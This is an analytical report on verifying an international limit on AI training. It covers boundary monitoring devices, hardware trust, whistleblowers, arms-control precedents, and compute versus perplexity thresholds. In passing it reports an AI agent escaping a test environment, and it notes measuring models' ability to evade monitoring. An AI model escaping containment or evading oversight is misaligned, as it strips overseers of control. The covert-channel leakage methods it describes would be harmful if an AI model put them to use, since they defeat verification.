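The device also rewrites the technical labels on ordinary traffic and releases the data on a fixed schedule, so that the owner cannot hide messages in the labels or the timing. Some labels have to be unpredictable for security, but either side could abuse the power to choose them, so the two sides would choose them together by a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a 0 or a 1 before seeing the other's choice. The result is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ, so neither side can control it.

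The largest remaining gap is that an owner could hide information in the model's own answers. Repeated runs can differ slightly, so the checks permit some variation, which could carry the hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would largely close this gap.

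A more basic limitation is that the device monitors only what leaves the site. It could make a forbidden model hard to take off site, but the owner could still train one and use it there. A short message might be enough to send out a useful result, such as the answer to a research question. The verifier in the reference case wants to know about the training run, so it would also need sensors, re-running or taps inside the cluster. It would have to inspect the building for other connections too, since the scheme works only if no data can leave by another route.

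### What engineers have built

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Features in commercial chips and a demonstration on private data | Security that a major state cannot break |
| Taps inside a cluster | Designs | Suitable hardware and a way to interpret the traffic |
| Power sensors | Accurate tests on single chips | Tests on large clusters and against owners who adapt |
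| Re-running samples | Exactly repeatable inference and small training experiments | A cluster that both states trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working proofs for some models | A much lower cost |
| Hashing traffic at the boundary | A software simulation | A working device and attempts to defeat it |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months, using mostly standard parts. Similar equipment already filters ordinary network traffic at the required speeds. Their cost estimate covers only the device, not the secure buildings or the facility for repeating the work.

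That facility again requires chips that both sides trust. To repeat a job exactly, the verifier may need the same type of chip as the owner, and the owner's country may have designed or made it. Specialists can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph them to look for hidden circuits, but this destroys the chip, and a modern one may have up to 100 layers. A 2026 review cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

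The verifier could instead imitate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. It could also repeat the work on its own country's chips and accept small differences in the results. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the suspect chips anyway and controlling all information going in or out, so that a hidden function could not send secrets home.

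Funding has been small for a problem of this size. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, and $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for related work. They think states could eventually verify large-scale AI work with confidence, and that several independent methods, including whistleblowers and intelligence, would make up for one another's weaknesses. But they expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

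Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspection as ready to use, but cites an earlier study that found the highest level of auditing, including checks of the hardware's own attestations, was not yet feasible. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access, for example to the owner's code, but this would expose some of the secrets the technology is supposed to protect.

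## State-run programmes and the secrets inspection would expose

Governments will find it hardest to grant inspectors extra access to sites where their own agencies work on AI. A company mainly has commercial secrets to protect, and its government can order it to admit inspectors. An intelligence agency or weapons laboratory may keep its AI work in the same building as unrelated secret projects, and the officials who would have to admit inspectors belong to the government under inspection.

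Military and civilian users may also share a cluster. Suppose a defence ministry rents a fifth of a commercial data centre that has 100,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, its 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. Inspectors could miss a violation if they ignored those chips, but they would have to handle military data to re-run a sample of the chips' work.

Outsiders learn much more from journalists, lawsuits and former employees about companies than about state programmes, especially where the government controls the press and the courts. As Coe and Vaynman note, such a government may also want to hide corruption or dissent within its armed forces. Staff are unlikely to reveal much, because anyone who describes classified work to a foreign official risks prison in either country.

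### What is known about state computing

Companies own most American AI compute, but ownership reveals little about who uses it. American intelligence agencies rent classified computing from the big cloud companies, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the American Genesis and Stargate investments as partnerships between government and business. It says companies make the most important decisions about AI, except in China's "state-directed AI labs". Neither government publishes a full account of the compute its armed forces and intelligence agencies use.

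El Capitan, a US government supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does classified work on nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI training. At 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months. The machine's size is public, but a foreign verifier could not confirm that it was simulating warheads without seeing the classified simulations. Outsiders know less about China's equivalents, because its supercomputing centres have largely stopped entering their newest machines in the international Top500 ranking.

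Chatham House thinks China "cannot accept" checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also thinks the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Both are judgments about present politics. Checks that keep the weights secret would partly answer the Chinese objection but would not remove the problem of letting foreigners into military buildings.

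### Why some technologies resist arms control

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this difference by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop along similar lines, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert it. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost.

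Inspections that check whether a country is complying with an agreement can also expose its military secrets, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors might visit a civilian drone factory to check that it was not making armed drones, but they could also learn how many drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some, such as rockets and satellites, changed over time, so the study has 29 cases.

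| Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Several agreements, some with intrusive inspections |
| Easy | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
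| Hard | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart by sight, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's low integration, which means that a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also thought inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

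Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. The superpowers held three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviets repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites served the armed forces and many civilian industries. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary disclosures could create "an unacceptable risk".

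Vaynman and Volpe attribute SALT I to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets, while another explanation credits better satellite photography. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets with the same boosters from the same sites. By 1971 the missiles had moved into silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors alone would not have been enough. A similar separation need not happen with AI, since a military model can train on the same chips as a commercial one.

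Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone" described earlier, partly because an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military. This is a forecast, not one of their 29 results, and their rules leave out components and technologies that only improve other weapons. The dead zone contains just five cases, and in one of them states did reach an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because its verification was so poor. That reading is defensible, but it makes the theory easier to confirm, since either a missing agreement or a weak one can count as support.

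### What a visible building settles

Satellites can usually find a large cluster because it is an industrial facility, even though software may be impossible to classify from outside. An agreement doesn't have to separate military from civilian AI. The reference case applies to every training run above the threshold, whether the result is a chatbot or a weapon. A cap on the number of chips at a site would be simpler still, because inspectors would only have to count them.

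A limit of that kind would make AI hardware more like warships and aircraft, which are easy to recognise although many parts of the state use them. Governments have protected their secrets in such cases by restricting where and when inspectors could look. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the time and area of inspections. Inspectors could similarly count chips arriving at a military data centre without entering the halls where the chips run.

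This answers much of the objection to limits on hardware, but less of the objection to limits on training. An American official made a similar point in 1967, arguing that foreign intelligence could often locate nuclear plants but usually could not determine what went on inside. Inspectors solved that problem by entering the plants. States could tolerate this because the plants held few unrelated secrets, whereas a cluster that an army uses for logistics, intelligence analysis and weapons design would hold many.

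### Iraq's obstruction of inspectors

A government may refuse inspections even if it is complying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. For years Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme, which came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after 1996, even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended all the programmes by then, with plans to resume them once sanctions ended.

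Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but a search would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe.

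Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime might also explain it. Obstruction is weaker evidence of cheating when a complying government also has reason to obstruct. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government is cheating, and that a cheater would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If a complying government would obstruct them only 10 per cent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of cheating to 90 per cent. If a complying government that feared a coup would do so 80 per cent of the time, obstruction raises it only to 53 per cent.

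In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman find that the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption. The United States invaded the following year. Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had not threatened the regime, and that this would have prevented the war. The evidence for Saddam's motives is good, but the claim about the war is less certain, because Iraq intended to restart its programmes and a favourable report might not have satisfied Washington for long.

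A security ministry that trained AI models on the same cluster it used to watch political opponents would have a similar reason to refuse foreign inspectors. Rival states could learn little from the refusal but might still treat it as proof of a violation.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the organisms are microscopic and much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

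The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research and made medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. Satellite photographs of the institutes could not show what their staff were growing.

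The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade under the Biological Weapons Convention before other governments had a detailed account from an insider. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist from the programme to defect, went to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By comparison, a secret AI training run might take only a few weeks or months.

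### Evidence from the people involved

People who work on a large secret project can reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to use this: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They consider these methods unusually quick to set up because none requires new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

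A whistleblower programme would show employees, in confidence, some of their employer's declarations so that they could spot false statements. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person. If all of them attended, a manager could not easily tell who had reported something. The verifier might offer anonymity and money, and would ask only questions from an agreed list so that honest staff did not reveal a model's design.

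In interviews, the verifier looks for violations that people reveal by accident. It might ask several engineers separately about the same training run and compare their answers. Engineers who have agreed on a false story may struggle to keep it consistent under detailed questioning. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them.

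Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations. But an agency may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source. Iraq's experience is also a reason to keep spies out of inspection teams, because their presence gives even a complying government grounds to obstruct.

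| Method | In an open state | In a closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Courts and the press offer some protection, but much less for classified work | Informants risk prison and reprisals against their families |
| Interviews | Staff can hire lawyers and contradict their employer | Officials can choose, coach and watch the people interviewed |
| National intelligence | Public records and easy travel provide many leads | Fewer public sources and stricter surveillance of foreigners |

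China can learn much about American companies from newspapers, court filings and former employees, while the United States has fewer such sources in China. Equal inspection rights would therefore leave China better informed than the United States. American negotiators would have reason to ask for more access than they offered, and Chinese leaders would have reason to see this as unfair. However, American openness largely disappears inside a classified programme, where staff sign secrecy agreements and managers limit what each person knows.

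The Soviet programme shows how far a closed state can suppress leaks. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. If only 5,000 of them understood its real purpose, and one senior insider defected in 15 years, that is one defection in 75,000 person-years. If each of the 5,000 had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the programme each year, as in the earlier example of scattered AI sites, there would have been about 750 reports.

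AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that even a highly automated project would need some managers, maintenance staff and human overseers. They suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could undo this training, but the people it asked to do so would then know about the violation.

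Personnel-based checks work best alongside technical ones. A state that tampered with its chips to defeat monitoring might need help from chip designers, factory staff and technicians, any of whom could reveal the plan. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

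A company in an open state may also withhold evidence, even from inspectors it has invited in. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase, with considerable uncertainty, to AI doing research and development.

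METR had unusually good access. A passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions data on training compute, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

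An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the company's account of the dangers from its own models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. The three METR reviewers, however, had worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. The two assessments are consistent with the idea that closer access uncovers more that the inspected party wants to keep secret, but they cover different subjects and are too few to establish a pattern.

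A House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted assessment, and on 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

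Coe and Vaynman suggest that rival states could use a third party much as Anthropic used METR. The third party would see the secrets and tell the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. This works only if both sides trust it to be competent, impartial and discreet. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is sceptical of relying on such trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published before the assessment, argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment, and that AI companies rarely make claims precise enough for outsiders to verify.

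A treaty could deal with the lack of precise claims by stating a rule. A third party could answer yes or no to whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a narrower question than how much AI is speeding up research. Trust would be harder to establish. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but wants the US Congress to use its legal powers to obtain the redacted material. Neither the United States nor China could compel the other in that way, and each would be asking for information that might help its own AI programme overtake its rival's.

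## Choosing a limit, judging the evidence and responding in time

An agreement to limit training runs could fail even if both governments admitted inspectors everywhere. The limit might no longer match the danger after a few years. The two sides might disagree about whether the same evidence was good enough. Or they might confirm a violation only after the forbidden model existed.

### How a compute threshold wears out

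The superpowers could cap missiles because inspectors can count them. With AI, governments fear capability, which nobody can count, so most proposals limit compute instead. A compute limit works only while the same amount of compute produces roughly the same capability, but it produces more every year because developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when an agreement is signed will take

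10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8) FLOP

after t months. The table converts this into the number of H100s that could finish the run in a year, at the speeds assumed earlier.

| Years after signing | Compute for the same performance (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2,800 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 125 |

After two years, a developer could build the model that worried the negotiators with an eighth of the permitted compute, and would not have to declare the run. The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, approximately, which means the saving after two years could be anywhere from threefold to nearly thirtyfold. The parties could lower the threshold each year to compensate, but it would then cover many more companies, and violators could exceed it at sites too small for satellites to find reliably.

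A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each used less than that, often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In the reference case, Anthropic would not have had to declare most of its new models.

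A limit on training compute would not cover inference, the computation used to run a trained model. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token it produces, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the model first reasons for a million tokens, the answer takes a thousand times as much computation and may be much better. A site with 100,000 H100s could produce about 20 such answers every second.

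In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers an agreement almost identical to the reference case and accepts both problems. Daley still defends monitoring compute for now, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination and so leaves evidence before the model is finished. On this view, the threshold is a warning indicator, and the parties will have to keep changing what they monitor. There is little precedent for this in arms control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the inspection procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

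### Proposals to limit capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit closer to capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To measure perplexity, testers show the model a text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all n tokens:

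L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a 40 per cent chance would score about 0.92. The table takes OpenAI's figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each into a typical probability, on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
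|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI had put itself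 at a competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. A treaty would have to settle all three questions.

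One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that a more efficient training method improves the score even if the developer uses no more chips. A METR researcher, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own scores, but objected that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and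 o3, had almost the same log-perplexity, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) log-perplexity, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could get around the limit with almost no loss, by changing its training so that the perplexity score gets worse but the finished model does not. A limit on the first stage would also push developers to do more in the second, which Kaplan considers riskier. Another Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

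Scores from different developers are not comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −ln p totalling 910 for each. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model scores 0.91 and the second scores 0.70, so the second appears to have reached the range that Pachocki associates with transformative capabilities. Testers could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters in a common text, but both developers would have to keep that text out of their training data.

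Kaplan would add three measurements: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check them. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

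These measurements probably track the danger more closely than compute does, but they would be much harder for a foreign verifier to check. The verifier can estimate a site's compute from its chips and power supply, but needs access to the model to test its capabilities. The secure facilities described earlier might run such a test without exposing the weights, but only on a model that the owner had declared. OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their proposals for companies, and most of those companies' strongest models are in one country. A treaty could use a compute threshold to decide which training runs each side must declare, and capability tests to decide what each side may do with the resulting models.

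Some critics reject numerical limits on AI altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the NIPP paper discussed earlier, call it a "category error" to treat a general-purpose capability as a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that neither computing time nor model weights, engineering talent or electricity is suitable for inspection or ceilings. (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

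Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against an agreement that tries to ban harmful uses, but weaker against one about hardware. They themselves want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including chips it already has and chips it rents, and that would also require knowing where the chips are. However, export controls can be useful even if many chips get past them, while a treaty has to satisfy each side that the other is not cheating on a scale that matters.

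### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have required inspections where suspicious tremors had started. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, but the number of inspections came to symbolize the whole dispute.

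Daley stresses that no technical expert had calculated either number. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept and how much spying it would risk in return. A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the choice. Suppose instruments record 20 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 60 and 92 per cent. Someone who feared a single test would think even seven visits far too few. Someone who thought a useful weapons programme needed several tests, and that being caught once would be disastrous for the cheater, might be satisfied with three.

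The argument over muffled explosions made agreement harder. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends a weaker signal through the surrounding rock. How much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, the difficulty of building such a cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and the consequences for a government caught trying. Both sides made technical claims, but technical evidence could not settle how much certainty to demand.

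The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed later that year, therefore left out underground tests.

A compute threshold is open to the same dispute. Negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden run the system must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon, and when to count several smaller runs as one. These choices determine how intrusive verification has to be. In the earlier example of re-running declared work, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent made the verifier's sample only 50 per cent larger, but detecting a run one-hundredth the size with a 95 per cent chance made it a hundred times larger. A politician who opposed the agreement could demand detection of the smaller run in the name of rigour, knowing that the other government would never accept it. Daley expects some challenges to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments" presented as engineering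 requirements.

### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security at a given moment. Daley's central claim is that in AI this trade-off can get worse as governments try to manage it. Suppose a government agrees to report each large site's computing every week. Its rival compares these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and works out when a laboratory runs its main experiments and how often its chips fail. The government responds by reporting only once a year. The rival now knows less about compliance, and legislators who never liked the agreement demand visits to the sites. Visits would reveal still more, so the government becomes even less willing to cooperate.

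According to Daley, AI makes each of these steps harder to control. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports, including old ones that a government has kept until better software is available. Better monitoring may therefore make the inspected side more reluctant. More efficient training also gives critics new reasons to say the threshold is out of date.

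Daley supports this with history and reasoning rather than measurements, and the historical evidence is mixed. In the second round of the INF talks, the factory-gate sensor let the Americans ask for much less access than before. So whether new technology worsens the cycle or interrupts it depends largely on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from other information.

Daley calls this property "filterability" and makes it the first requirement for an agreement. Technical experts would establish what each monitoring method could reveal besides compliance. The parties would limit how long the verifier may keep data, and the inspected side could check what the verifier had collected and kept.

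The experts would also have to test how much a verifier could learn from repeated questions. Suppose a company has used less than 10²⁶ FLOP on a project and answers only yes or no when the verifier asks whether the total exceeds some figure. The verifier learns little from one answer, but if it may choose a new figure each time, it can halve the range with each answer and locate the total to within about 10²³ FLOP after ten. A treaty would therefore have to specify the allowed questions as well as protect the answers. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

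The second remedy is to test whether the doubts about monitoring are justified. Experts would attack the monitoring system under conditions agreed beforehand, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat the tests and report the remaining uncertainty as a range. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without explaining how to evade the system. A government that wanted more access would then have to cite a weakness the tests had found.

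Daley wants this work to start before negotiators commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty later adopted. Work on AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. It would also need people who could judge the results. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

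These measures could slow the cycle, but Daley does not claim they would stop it. If either government distrusted the panel, the two governments would argue about the panel instead of the evidence.

### When a violation comes to light too late

A site with 100,000 H100s takes about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose sensors raise an alarm on the second day, analysts need a week to rule out a fault, the owner has five days to explain and inspectors take three more to arrive. They would reach the site on day 17, 12 days before the run ends. If the owner used 300,000 chips, the run would end around day 10, before the inspectors arrived. A system that relied on annual declarations might not detect either run for months.

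Once a training run is over, a violation is very hard to undo. Under the INF Treaty, a party could destroy a banned missile in front of inspectors. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Nobody can prove that the owner has deleted every copy. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". This information is still somewhat useful, because the owner needs many chips to run thousands of copies at once, and other governments could try to restrict access to those chips. They could do much less about a model that was dangerous on a few machines.

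In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of being found out does not by itself deter a government from breaking an agreement. The government must also expect the response to hurt it more than the violation helps it. The injured side may be slow to respond because its evidence is disputed or its voters do not want a new arms race.

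Germany's rearmament after the First World War is the standard example. Dodge and Hochberg note that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it. They take this as evidence against arms control with hostile states. It is also evidence that better monitoring would not have helped, because governments already knew enough to act.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would also be weak because both countries can veto action by the UN Security Council, which handles breaches of nuclear agreements. Each would therefore have to respond to the other's violations on its own, and the obvious responses, sabotage and resuming the AI race, could endanger both.

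### Why governments don't ask for challenge inspections

Even a strong right to inspect is of little use if nobody exercises it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, despite serious accusations of cheating.

One reason is that countries can be reluctant to confront a great power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that formal challenge inspections "historically go uninvoked" when the violator has a great power as its patron, because accusing the violator also means confronting the patron. The United States and China are great powers themselves, so smaller countries would have even more reason to avoid accusing them.

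A government that demands an inspection also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that a rival is cheating, and that inspectors would find proof of actual cheating half the time. The inspection then has a 30 per cent chance of finding proof and a 70 per cent chance of making the accuser look wrong. The accuser might have to disclose intelligence to strengthen its case, and lose the source. The rival could also respond with its own demands. A government may therefore keep quiet even when it thinks a violation is more likely than not, and a potential violator can take that into account.

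### Automatic triggers and graduated penalties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international body that could start an inspection without waiting for an accusation. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and an unusual pattern would automatically lead to an inspection. Members could still request inspections, and the most important sites would also receive routine visits. Existing treaties offer some support for continuous monitoring, since international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

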